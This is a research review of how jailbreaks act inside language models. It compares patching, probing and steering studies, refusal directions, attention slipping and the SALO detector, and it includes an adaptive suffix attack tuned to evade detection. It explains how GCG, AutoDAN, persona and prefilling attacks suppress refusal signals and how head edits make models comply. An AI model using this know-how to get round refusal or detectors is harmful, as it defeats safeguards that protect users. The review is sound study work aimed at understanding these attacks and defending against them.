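The same movement can mean different things depending on where it begins, so a jailbreak's path can't be interpreted from its steps alone. Researchers often describe the path by its direction, as a drift towards the safe region or away from refusal. In the cubic map, though, a step of +0.05 occurs at three values of x. At 0.1 the state has just crossed the boundary and is speeding up, at 0.946 it is settling into compliance, and at −1.046 it is settling into refusal.

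*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* measured how much information is lost in this way, though on science questions rather than jailbreaks. It trained detectors to pick the correct answer from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A detector given only the differences between successive layers, h(l+1) − h(l), was right 62.2% of the time. A linear probe on a single middle-layer vector, which records only position, reached 68.6%. Adding two compressed descriptions of position to the layer differences raised accuracy to about 74%.

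In principle, we can work out an activation's position at any layer if we know its starting point and every step after it. The column above the last template token starts from the same vector for every prompt, so the steps alone are enough to compare positions across prompts. But a study that keeps only part of the path, or only the direction of drift, can lose this information. For example, the late drift of AutoDAN prompts towards benign neighbours doesn't show whether they crossed a boundary at layer 22 or had been on the complying side since layer 12.

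### Do different attacks end in one place?

No one appears to have measured whether activations from different jailbreaks move closer together over the layers, as the convergence test requires. The nearest substitute comes from He and colleagues, who found two influential attention heads in Llama-2-7b. One, in layer 21, pushes the output towards refusal words, and the other, in layer 26, pushes it towards affirmative ones. They scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its level on the prompts that normally activate it:

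| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten and embedded) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted in code) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (rewritten by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN (evolved persona text) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
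| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The attacks vary widely in how strongly they activate the refusal and affirmation heads. DeepInception resembles a harmless prompt, GCG and PAIR activate both heads almost fully, and GPTFuzz activates neither much. He et al. conclude that all the attacks suppress the refusal signal and strengthen the affirmative one, but in this model GCG and PAIR activate the refusal head about as strongly as plain harmful prompts do.

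This is evidence against a single endpoint, at least up to layer 26. The remaining five or six layers could still remove the differences between attacks, but convergence so close to the output would be weak evidence for an attractor.

A defender of the capture version could fairly object that the table mixes two kinds of jailbreak. Those that first draw a refusal have not reached the jailbroken state by the end of the prompt, so we shouldn't expect to find them in its basin. The three attacks that the probes rated safe at every layer are similar on the affirmation head. But their refusal scores range from 0.10, close to harmless prompts, to 0.48, about halfway to plain harmful ones, and we can't tell from two numbers whether thousands of others match. GCG is also hard to reconcile with the capture version, because in one lens example "Sure" ranked first but "Sorry" remained a strong candidate.

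Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* reports distances for the start of the reply rather than for the prompt. She attached a learned suffix to each of 800 harmful prompts for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which refused 752 of them and complied with 47. She averaged the activations of the first eight tokens of each reply and measured the mean distance from each test reply to its five nearest training examples in each group.

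Refusals were 1.33 units from their nearest refusals. Compliant replies to harmful prompts were 2.98 units from their nearest compliant replies and 2.91 from their nearest refusals, so they were no closer to one another than to refusals. The small sample inflates the 2.98 figure, because each compliant reply had only 33 compliant replies as possible neighbours, compared with 526 refusals. But benign replies had 527 possible neighbours and were still 2.90 units from their nearest benign replies, so refusals do seem to be unusually close together.

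The escape version predicts a tight refusal region and a loose compliant one. We would expect the same pattern if the model refuses in a few stock phrases and answers each question in different words. Xu's averages include the activations of those words, so they can't separate the two explanations. Measuring at the last template token, before the model has written anything, would rule out the wording of the reply as a direct cause. If refused prompts move closer together at that token from one middle layer to the next while jailbreaks stay spread out, that would be much better evidence that only refusal has a basin.

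## What does activation patching show about where refusal is won or lost?

Activation patching can show which activations a jailbreak's outcome depends on, while recording the jailbreak's path through the layers does not. Researchers have used patching to find which activations can make a model refuse a harmless prompt, and which can stop a jailbreak that would otherwise succeed.

### Just after the harmful word

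In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "cake" in the same question. They ran the harmful prompt through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and saved its activations. Then they ran the harmless prompt and replaced its activations at one token, in three consecutive layers, with the saved ones. They repeated this across tokens and layers and measured how likely the model was to answer "I'm sorry" after each patch. Some patches raised the probability of "I'm" but led to "I'm happy", so the researchers also checked for a full refusal.

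Patches before the changed word did nothing, because causal attention makes those vectors identical in both runs. Patches at the harmful word triggered refusal from the shallow layers up, which is unsurprising because copying the vector for "bomb" over the one for "cake" in an early layer amounts to changing the word. At the next token, here the question mark, patches had almost no effect in the shallow layers and the strongest effect in the middle layers. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one.

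The pattern was similar across 40 pairs on different topics. Patching worked at deeper layers for tokens further from the harmful word. That makes sense if attention carries information about the word to later tokens over several layers, since there is little to copy from a token until that information arrives.

The researchers then directly compared patching the token after the harmful word with patching the last token, using 160 pairs and two models with 3 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching the token after the harmful word caused refusal in more than 60% of cases at its peak, while patching the last token did so in about 30%. When they patched six tokens at once, the last position did slightly better, but the prompts were short, so those six tokens often included the ones just after the harmful word.

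Hu and colleagues' patching experiment supports only the claim that the vector just after the harmful word carries enough information to trigger refusal. They draw a stronger conclusion, that the model constructs its refusal at that point and that the last token holds a weakened copy. But a patch just after the harmful word changes what every later token attends to, including the template tokens and the reply. A patch at the last token leaves the harmless prompt's activations in place at every other position, and the model keeps attending to them as it writes. The earlier patch could therefore have a larger effect even if refusal formed only in the template.

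The vector may also carry information about harmfulness rather than refusal, since Zhao and colleagues found that models encode the two separately. A patch that passes later layers the information that the question is about a bomb would be enough to make the model refuse.

### Two answers about position

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They copied activations from harmless requests into harmful ones in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They changed only the information that attention carries from earlier positions to the last token, and measured compliance with a probe on the last layer. Patching the information from the template tokens, in a few important attention heads, greatly raised compliance. Patching the information from the request had much less effect in most models.

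They also kept the template patches in place while the models wrote their replies. This made the models comply with harmful requests about as often as three established jailbreak methods did, or more often, although the requests themselves were unchanged.

The two studies are consistent once we account for how far each patch spreads. Hu and colleagues let a patch's effect travel through all the later tokens. Leong and colleagues blocked that route by patching the request after the template tokens had already collected information from it. Most likely, a signal of harm forms near the harmful word, moves into the template tokens, and reaches the last token mainly from there.

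A jailbreak can therefore succeed by interrupting the transfer of the harm signal to the template tokens. Leong and colleagues probed the last of these tokens in Llama-3-8B. During failed attacks, the signal started low, then rose sharply in the middle layers to the level of plain harmful requests. During successful attacks, it rose only modestly. The rise in failed attacks looks like recovery towards a refusal basin, but attention could also produce it without a basin, by delivering the signal late.

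### What a suffix cannot change

Because attention is causal, adding a suffix does not change the vectors at the request's tokens at any layer from those in the refused run, provided the request is still split into the same tokens. Any signal of harm at those tokens is therefore still there when the attack succeeds. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces the effect of GCG suffixes to information that flows from the suffix to the last template tokens. Suffixes that work on many requests dominate this flow more strongly.

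This limits what a jailbreak attractor could be. If the state is the whole row of vectors, a suffix jailbreak and the refused run share every vector up to the end of the request, so only the later vectors could have moved into another basin. Prefilling leaves the entire prompt unchanged, so only the vectors after the prompt could have moved.

The guarantee does not cover text placed before the request, such as a persona, or attacks that rewrite the request. Park, Park and Kang (2025) study a simple rewrite, putting the request in the past tense, which often gets models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The new tokens have their own vectors, and experiments are needed to tell whether these still carry a signal of harm.

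Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied several kinds of attack together, including suffixes, personas and many-shot prompts. They measured how much each attention head in two Llama models contributes to the refusal direction at the end of the instruction. Successful attacks suppressed about 20 heads, mostly in layers 0 to 3. A similar number, mainly in layers 5 to 12, responded more strongly than they did to plain harmful requests. The suppression came from the tokens of the attack text. The request's own tokens contributed little to either group, so we cannot tell from these results whether the attack text also drew attention away from the request.

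### A detector for the earlier signal

Hu and colleagues built a detector, SALO, to look for the signal at all tokens instead of only the last one. It takes the vectors from about ten middle layers and passes small filters over them, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens. It keeps each filter's highest response anywhere in the prompt and combines these into a score. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks, then set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set made up largely of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. At this threshold, SALO and a linear probe flagged these percentages of harmful prompts:

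| Prompts (SALO / linear probe) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 99.0 / 99.0 | 99.0 / 98.7 | 98.3 / 93.4 |
| Prefilling | 99.4 / 96.5 | 99.4 / 68.1 | 98.8 / 87.3 |
| GCG suffixes | 88.3 / 82.9 | 96.5 / 71.0 | 85.4 / 64.2 |
| AutoDAN personas | 98.8 / 99.2 | 98.8 / 32.0 | 100.0 / 98.8 |

The paper's text claims that SALO beats the probe on GCG by up to 75% on Mistral, while its results table shows a lead of 25.5 percentage points. A simple filter that flags improbable text caught every GCG suffix but did badly on most other attacks.

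These rates seem to cover all attack prompts, including those the model refused anyway. Only about 12% of GCG prompts succeeded against Llama, and SALO missed about 15%, so it could have missed every successful one. The Mistral results are much better evidence, because 55% of GCG prompts succeeded and SALO missed only 3.5% of all prompts, so it must have caught at least 94% of the successful jailbreaks. For AutoDAN on Mistral, it caught at least 98%. The AutoDAN result is particularly informative because the causal-attention guarantee does not apply to persona text that precedes a request.

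SALO detects a signal that survives in many successful jailbreaks, but that signal may not be a path across layers and tokens. When the researchers replaced the filters with ones that look at a single token in a single layer, detection on Llama fell from 85.4% to 80.0% for GCG and from 100% to 98% for AutoDAN, and rose slightly for plain requests and prefilling. Averaging the filters' responses over the prompt, instead of keeping the highest, reduced AutoDAN detection to zero. Detection therefore depends much more on picking out a few strong positions than on following the signal from one layer or token to the next.

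Hu and colleagues also tested a plain difference between means, read at the last token. It detected only 0.4% of GCG prompts on Llama and none on Qwen, which they take as a sign that suffixes suppress the signal at the last token. They may be right, but the same readout detected only 13% of plain harmful requests on Llama and 50% on Qwen, so much of its failure has nothing to do with jailbreaks.

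In an adaptive test, the researchers optimised suffixes both to jailbreak Qwen2.5-7B and to evade SALO. SALO still detected 84.3% of the 70 prompts, down from 98.6% for ordinary GCG suffixes. The attack succeeded on 7% of prompts, down from 25.7%, and only one prompt both succeeded and escaped detection. But the search ran for only 50 steps and put most of its weight on evasion, so a more patient attacker might do better.

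As Hu and colleagues argue, causal attention prevents an appended suffix from changing the vectors at the request's tokens. Yet some suffixes pushed SALO's score below the threshold, probably by adding features that SALO associates with harmless prompts. If so, the signal at the request was still present, but the added features outweighed it in SALO's score. This casts doubt on their claim that an attacker can't suppress the signal without destroying the harmful meaning of the prompt.

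SALO also depends on the model recognising harm. Hu and colleagues warn that it may miss encoded requests, such as Base64 text that the model fails to decode, but they do not measure how often this happens.

### Repairing a successful jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, takes a jailbreak that worked and looks for the smallest set of changes that would make the model refuse again. Each change copies part of a vector from the run where the model refused the plain request into the jailbreak run. They drew the prompts from Kirch and colleagues' collection of 35 attack methods. Probes from that earlier work transferred poorly between families of attack, which is one reason to explain each jailbreak separately instead of looking for a single cause.

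LOCA first matches every token in the jailbreak to one in the plain request, repeating or skipping the request's vectors where the lengths differ. Matching the instruction tokens at random worked about as well. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in a refused request carry a similar safety signal, so it hardly matters which one is used for the patch.

LOCA then scores possible patches. It doesn't replace a whole vector, but only its component along one direction v, taken from a sparse autoencoder. With h_o for the vector from the refused run and h_j for the one from the jailbreak, the score is

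d = (∇KL · v) × ((h_o − h_j) · v)

KL measures how much the jailbreak run and the refused run differ in their predictions for the first answer token, and is zero when the predictions match. The first factor is how fast KL changes as the vector moves along v, and the second is how far the patch would move the vector. If KL falls by 0.5 per unit and the patch moves the vector by 1.5 units, the predicted change in KL is −0.75. The score is a linear estimate, so LOCA can rank all the patches without running the model separately for each one.

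LOCA applies the patch with the most negative score, runs the model again, recalculates all the scores, and repeats this up to 20 times. It recalculates because one patch can make another redundant or more effective. Two earlier methods, which average the slope over tokens and choose all their patches at once, often failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layer by which refusal generally returned | Average patches needed |
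|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 7 | 6–8 in early layers |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 36 | 9, then fewer in later layers |

Differences between the autoencoders could help explain why Llama appears to settle refusal much earlier than Gemma-3 does. The Llama autoencoder's training data included chat, while those for the Gemma models were trained only on general text. Better directions might make repairs possible in earlier layers.

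"Refusal" here means that the most likely first token matches the first token of the original refusal. This measure can be wrong when a jailbroken reply also opens with "I", either because the model refuses and then complies, or because the prompt asks for that opening. In about 10% of Llama's pairs, the refusal and the jailbroken reply began with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja also had an automatic grader judge full replies to 50 Llama jailbreaks. With all 20 patches applied, LOCA again did better than the earlier methods, but whether six to eight patches are enough to keep Llama refusing for a whole reply is unknown.

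### From the request to the template

The tokens LOCA patched changed with depth. In layer 3 of Llama, they were mostly instruction tokens, meaning everything the user typed. In layer 7 there was no strong skew towards either instruction or template tokens, and by layer 15 the selection favoured template tokens. The skew in layer 15 is striking because a jailbreak can have hundreds of instruction tokens, while the template has only a handful. The instruction tokens still patched there were largely punctuation. Gemma-2 showed a similar shift.

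This agrees well with the other patching results. Hu and colleagues found the strongest signal at the token after the harmful word, which can be a punctuation mark, and Leong and colleagues found that the last token relies mainly on the template. No single layer or token determines whether the model refuses. Restoring refusal in early layers requires patching at the instruction tokens, but by the middle layers patching at the template tokens often works better.

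In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, an AutoDAN jailbreak asks how to get firearms illegally, and the explanation depends on the layer. In layer 11, two patches were enough. The first strengthened a feature for harmful requests at the template's "assistant" token, and the second weakened a feature for requests to write code at a punctuation mark in the prompt. This suggests that the persona hid the harm and made the request look like a programming task. In layer 3, LOCA needed five patches, most of which involved features for generic or harmless text. The last one *strengthened* a feature for harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misunderstood what that feature represents.

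### Do so few patches rule out a deep basin?

The capture test is whether a jailbroken model is hard to return to refusal. LOCA's results suggest, at first sight, that it isn't, because a few patches restore the refusing first token even though the rest of the jailbreak text stays in place and later layers can still attend to it. If compliance were a strong attractor, we might expect those layers to pull the activations back toward compliance.

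But a single patch can move the state across a basin's boundary, however deep the basin is, so the number of patches does not measure the size of the push. In the cubic map, for example, a run that has settled at 1 returns to refusal after one patch that copies −1 from a refused run. If only a few patches are needed, the difference between refusing and complying is concentrated in a few components, which could be true with or without a basin.

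The sizes of the patches would be more informative. In the firearms example, the five patches in layer 3 moved the whole row by about 1.9 units, and the two in layer 11 moved it by about 2.1. (These are the square roots of the summed squares of the individual changes.) Vectors usually get longer with depth, so the push in layer 11 was probably smaller relative to the vectors' length. Capture predicts a relatively larger push in layer 11, because a state that has had more layers to settle should be harder to move. This is some evidence against a deep compliance basin, but it comes from a single jailbreak, and Kumar and Ahuja do not report the vectors' lengths.

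A simpler explanation for why fewer patches are needed at deeper layers is that the relevant information is spread over many instruction tokens in early layers and collected by the template tokens in later ones. One patch can then replace several.

The individual steps also bear on the threshold test. Deep inside a basin, we would expect small changes to have little effect until the state neared the boundary. In layer 3, KL fell from 4.03 after the first patch to 2.71, 0.99, 0.77 and 0.40, with no long flat stretch before refusal returned. Across 28,000 patches on Llama, the linear estimates correlated with the actual changes at 0.81. However, LOCA selects the changes with the largest predicted effect, so it may miss flat regions in most other directions.

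That selection is the main reason LOCA is a weaker test of a basin than random pushes. The firearms prompt had about 670 tokens, and the autoencoder has more than 125,000 directions for each, so LOCA had tens of millions of possible patches to choose from. Activations could return to a basin after most small pushes, which is what the recovery test measures, and still be easy to move out of it with one well-chosen patch.

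Testing for a basin with a random push also requires measuring whether later layers shrink the displacement, and LOCA's experiments record only the change in the prediction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random push's typical component along any given direction is only 1/64 of its length, so it will rarely restore refusal whether or not there is a basin. Its failure to restore refusal is therefore little evidence either way.

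Yin and colleagues tested the other direction, from refusal to compliance, by subtracting the refusal component from the outputs of selected attention heads while Llama-3-8B read requests it normally refuses. Editing eight of the 21 heads that attacks suppress made the model comply 95% of the time, and editing all 21 raised this to 99.5%. Editing 21 random heads made it comply only 4% of the time. So refusal withstands most edits of this kind but not a few well-chosen ones. A refusal basin with a nearby exit would behave this way, and so would a model without basins in which a few heads carry most of the refusal signal.

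To run the capture test properly, researchers could find the smallest patch that changes the answer in each direction, using the same layer for both, and compare the two sizes. They would also have to run the recovery test on the jailbroken prompt.

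## Do simpler explanations fit the evidence as well?

The patching results fit models both with and without a refusal basin. To be useful, the attractor account must explain something that simpler accounts do not.

### A weaker refusal signal

The linear-suppression account requires only that a jailbreak lower the activations' score along the refusal direction. The clearest evidence from a real attack is a small 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They found one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and collected 128 harmful instructions that this model normally refuses. They ran each instruction alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Activations at the last token stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction when the suffix was random, but the adversarial suffix reduced that alignment to about the level of harmless instructions.

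The eight attention heads that wrote most to the refusal direction on plain harmful instructions wrote far less to it when the adversarial suffix was added. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but with the suffix they attended mainly to the suffix. The diverted attention seems to have caused the suppression in this example, but the researchers only observed the two changes together. They did not restore the attention to see whether refusal came back.

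As they point out, this result comes from one suffix in one small model. It may not generalise, since He and colleagues later found that some suffix prompts in Llama-2-7b activated a refusal head as strongly as plain harmful prompts did.

Some models can also answer safely without the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several models so that no component could write to this direction, then tried 159 harmful requests. Without a system prompt, the edit succeeded on 61–80% of requests in the three Llama-2 models. With the default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it succeeded on 23% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The Qwen models complied with 75–84% either way. So Llama-2 seems to have a second way to avoid harmful answers, which a written instruction can activate.

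### More than one direction

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of request that a model should decline. Some requests were harmful, while others left out necessary information, asked for something the model cannot do, or treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet pushing activations far enough along any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

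Pushes from many angles could end in the same behaviour because of a basin, but a linear model predicts this too. If refusal depends only on the score along one direction, a push at 60° to that direction has half the effect per unit of length, so it must be twice as long to have the same effect. The results fit the linear model reasonably well. At a steering strength of 30, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. At a strength of 100, it refused 88–100%.

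Removing a direction gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions ended at most 14% of refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended 81%. Removing the mixed direction also ended the most refusals in Llama-3-8B (70%) and Qwen-7B (87%). Removing a single direction can therefore still end most refusals, but the result depends a good deal on which prompts researchers use to find the direction. It is hard to explain why Joad and colleagues write that removing the general safety direction made safety-style refusals collapse, when in their table this ended only 2–14% of refusals.

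Models also refuse questions that they lack the knowledge to answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike a quarter to halfway through the layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79. The parts specific to each kind emerged mainly in the last layers. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

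One of their checks bears on the escape version of the attractor hypothesis, which predicts that the activations of refused prompts converge. At the last prompt token, the two refused prompts in a pair were less alike, on average, than their two answerable versions, at every layer and in all six models. In Llama-3-8B, the average cosine similarity was 0.90 for the refused prompts and 0.94 for the answerable ones. This is some evidence against one basin for all refusals, but weak evidence against a basin for safety refusals alone, because each pair contained only one safety refusal.

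### Attention drawn elsewhere

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention diversion with a ratio for each attention head:

attention rate = (attention to the request with jailbreak text present) / (attention to the request alone)

The researchers measured attention from the last prompt token to the request. As a search algorithm optimised a 60-token suffix over 2,000 steps, the median rate of this attention in Gemma-2-9B fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. Three other models showed the same pattern. For persona and many-shot attacks, the researchers replaced part of a finished jailbreak with the placeholder "x". The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

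The placeholders are a weak control because meaningful text probably attracts more attention than a row of x's, whether or not it is a jailbreak. Harmless text of the same length would have been a better comparison. The rates also cover all heads, although only a few seem to carry most of the refusal signal. Attention from the last token may also matter less than attention from the other template tokens, since Leong and colleagues found that information about the request reaches the last token mainly through them.

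Hu, Chen and Ho also tested a defence that sharpens attention by dividing the attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax, and jailbreaks succeeded less often. They suggest that sharper attention may return to the harmful request and trigger refusal, or may settle on the jailbreak text, so that the model misses the request altogether. In the second case, the attack fails even though attention slips further from the request. The defence can therefore work whether or not slipping causes jailbreaks.

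Some attacks fit this account poorly in any case. An encoded request, for example, contains no plainly harmful words that could lose attention.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This would reconcile Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction with earlier work they cite, in which suffixes barely changed the representation of harmfulness. The SALO detector's success on many working jailbreaks also suggests that a signal of harm often survives.

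Jailbreaks can weaken a model's internal representation of harmfulness. Ball and colleagues studied 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and measured how closely activations at the end of the instruction matched a harmfulness direction. Successful jailbreaks lowered this match in most models, but the size of the drop did not predict how often a jailbreak worked. Two types, one that buries the request among distracting tasks and one that asks for poems, lowered the match most but were not the most successful. In Qwen1.5-14B, a persona jailbreak lowered it relatively little and worked on about 96% of requests. Adding the harmfulness direction also made models refuse harmless questions, so the direction may partly represent refusal.

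Refusal can also fail to appear when nothing disguises the harm. When Epifantsev and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, the refusal signal stayed near its benign level. In this format, Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on questions it never refused. Removing the refusal direction hardly changed the model's choice of answer, which suggests that the direction carries a safety signal and not the answer itself. "Escape" may be a misleading word for cases like this, because the activations may never have entered a refusing state.

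Separating harm from refusal identifies which signal a jailbreak leaves in place, but doesn't explain what breaks the link between the two. It is hard to count this as a rival to the attractor account, because a model could represent harm along one direction and have a refusal basin along another.

### One mechanism or many?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether different jailbreaks work the same way. Ball and colleagues computed a vector for each jailbreak type by subtracting mean activations on plain requests from mean activations on the same requests with the jailbreak. In four models that are easy to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran stopped most jailbreaks of every type, including gibberish suffixes. This cut the average success rate from 100% to 14% or less, while a random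 vector of the same length left it at 57–71%.

This is good causal evidence that the attacks share something, but the cosines do not show that the activations lie close together. All the vectors start from the same plain requests, which makes some similarity likely. If the means for the plain requests and two types of jailbreak formed an equilateral triangle, the two jailbreak vectors would have a cosine of 0.5, even though the jailbreaks would be as far from each other as from the plain requests. Even at a cosine of 0.66, if the vectors are equally long, the jailbreaks are 0.82 times as far from each other as from the plain requests. So different jailbreaks had probably not converged on one place at this middle layer.

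Most of what the jailbreaks share seems to be a reduced signal of harm. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors, subtracting those vectors blocked fewer jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, 48% still succeeded, up from 2%. In MPT 7B, though, the figure rose only from 5% to 7%, so the attacks must share something else in that model.

Kirch and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with probes that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. For attack methods in the training data, the probes were at least 80% accurate in three of five models and at least 70% in the other two. They then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

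Both results could be right. A probe can learn the style of the attacks that usually succeed, and it will then fail on a new style even if the new attack suppresses refusal in the same way. A steering vector can work if it has a large enough component along a shared direction, even if the rest of it differs. Different attacks may therefore begin differently and still have a common effect on refusal, as linear suppression predicts. The capture version also predicts that the activations converge, and these studies provide no evidence that they do.

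Kirch and colleagues also report that pushes guided by non-linear probes changed compliance more than pushes along a linear probe's direction. This counts against the simplest form of linear suppression, in which jailbreaks act along one fixed direction. But they tuned the two kinds separately, so some of the difference may come from the size of the pushes.

### A theory of why jailbreaks persist

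Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, ask why safety training leaves jailbreaks possible at all. They treat a prompt as a point in a continuous space, made up of the vectors of its tokens. Let g be the direction in this space that most quickly moves the model from refusing to answering, and let u, with length 1, be a direction that changes how harmful the model takes the request to be. They remove the part of g that lies along u:

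R = g − (g · u)u

If g is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then R is (0, 4). A small step along R makes the model more likely to answer and, to first order, doesn't change its estimate of how harmful the request is. R is called a refusal-escape direction. In the full theory, u can be several directions and vary from prompt to prompt.

The theory rests on two main assumptions. The first is that, near a harmful prompt, only a limited set of directions affects the model's reading of the harm. The second is that the functions involved are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, across a connected region that also contains harmless prompts. If two analytic functions agree on any small open part of such a region, they agree on all of it.

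The main theorem then follows from two requirements on the attention and perceptron layers. They must compute one particular function on harmful prompts to remove every refusal-escape direction, and another on harmless prompts to keep the model useful. No choice of weights can meet both requirements exactly unless both come from the same analytic function.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the word "exactly". The function e^(10(x − 2)) is analytic and equals 1 at x = 2, so it cannot be zero everywhere between 0 and 1, but it stays below 0.00005 there. In the same way, a model might make its refusal-escape directions negligible and remain useful, since the theorem sets no minimum size for them. Real prompts also consist of whole tokens, so a small step along R may not correspond to any token.

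Chen and colleagues tested five models and five attacks by moving gradually from each plain request to its jailbreak. Where the jailbreak had extra tokens, those tokens started as vectors of zeros. Many prompts produced a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path. This may not mean that the refusal boundary is very close to the plain request, because these models rescale each vector before a layer processes it, which can restore much of the strength of a token inserted at 5% of its length.

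They also found that refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering. Their experiments illustrate the theory without really testing it. For suffixes, the result follows from the set-up, because they estimated u from the request's own tokens, so anything that happens at added tokens counts as an escape.

The theorem applies whether or not there are attractors, so it isn't evidence for either side of the dispute over them. It requires only a slope from refusing to answering, and slopes exist with or without basins. The cubic map from earlier is analytic and still has two basins.

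### What an S-shaped curve can show

When researchers plot how often a model complies against how strongly they push its activations, the curve is often S-shaped. A boundary between two basins could produce this shape, but so can the final softmax alone.

For example, start both the additive model and the cubic map at −0.3 and push them towards compliance. Suppose the logit difference in favour of complying is 20 times the final state in the additive model, and 6 times the state after eight steps in the cubic map. These factors give both models the same starting and finishing values:

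| Push | Additive model: logit difference | Additive model: chance of complying | Cubic map: logit difference | Cubic map: chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | −4 | 1.8% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | −2 | 12% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 88% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 99.8% | 6 | 99.8% |

Both probability curves are S-shaped, even though the additive model has no basins and its logit difference rises linearly. The cubic map's curve is steeper, but a larger factor would make the additive model's just as steep. So an S-shaped probability curve is evidence of a softmax, which all these models have.

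An S-shaped logit curve is better evidence, but attention also contains a softmax, which can produce such a curve without a basin. Suppose the logit difference in favour of refusing is 12 times the share of attention on the harmful words, minus 6. If the attention score of the jailbreak text rises in steps of 2, from 4 below that of the harmful words to 4 above, the logit difference goes from 5.8 to 4.6, 0, −4.6 and −5.8, flattening at both ends.

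Averages over many prompts add another complication. When Joad and colleagues pushed Llama-3-8B along the direction for requests to assist crimes, it refused 44%, 45%, 46%, 53% and 60% of harmful prompts as the strength rose from 0 to 1 in equal steps. At a strength of 2.5 it refused all of them. Each prompt could respond in a straight line and simply cross from answering to refusing at a different strength. The curve would then show how far the prompts started from the crossing point, and it would be S-shaped if most of them started at a similar distance. (The paper also gives the starting rate as 50%, so the figures may come from different runs.)

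The same shape can appear when the model never stops refusing. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B ten prompts asking for things it normally declines to reveal, such as its system prompt. They pushed its activations along the direction for harmful content and counted words such as "harmful" and "illegal" in the replies. As they strengthened the push in equal steps, the count per 100 tokens rose from 2.6 to 4.0, 7.1, 9.5 and 10.4. With pushes in random directions, it stayed between 1.1 and 2.2.

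This curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but the model still refused more than 80% of the time, so a boundary between refusing and complying doesn't explain the shape. The top of the curve may flatten just because a reply has room for a limited number of such words. A boundary between two kinds of refusal could also explain the shape, but ten prompts and a word count are not much evidence for one.

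### How each account fares on the four tests

Linear suppression does fairly well on the convergence test. It predicts that jailbreaks share a low refusal score but otherwise differ. The jailbreak vectors of Ball and colleagues fit that prediction, but the attacks in Llama-2-7b that fully activated a refusal head do not. On the threshold test, linear suppression predicts a steady change in the logit difference. The successive patches that Kumar and Ahuja applied to one jailbreak fit this, but the flat-jump-flat curves that Janiak and colleagues found for ordinary text rule out a proportional response in general. A more realistic version of linear suppression would let some components saturate, but it would then be hard to distinguish from the basin accounts on this test.

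If jailbreaks work by diverting attention, refusal should return once the harm signal arrives. Patching in signals from the refused request does restore refusal in many successful jailbreaks. Attention diversion also explains why adding text can work even when it leaves every vector at the request unchanged. It is less convincing as a complete explanation because it explains little about encoded requests, and the best evidence that attention causes the change comes from patching studies, not from measurements of attention slipping.

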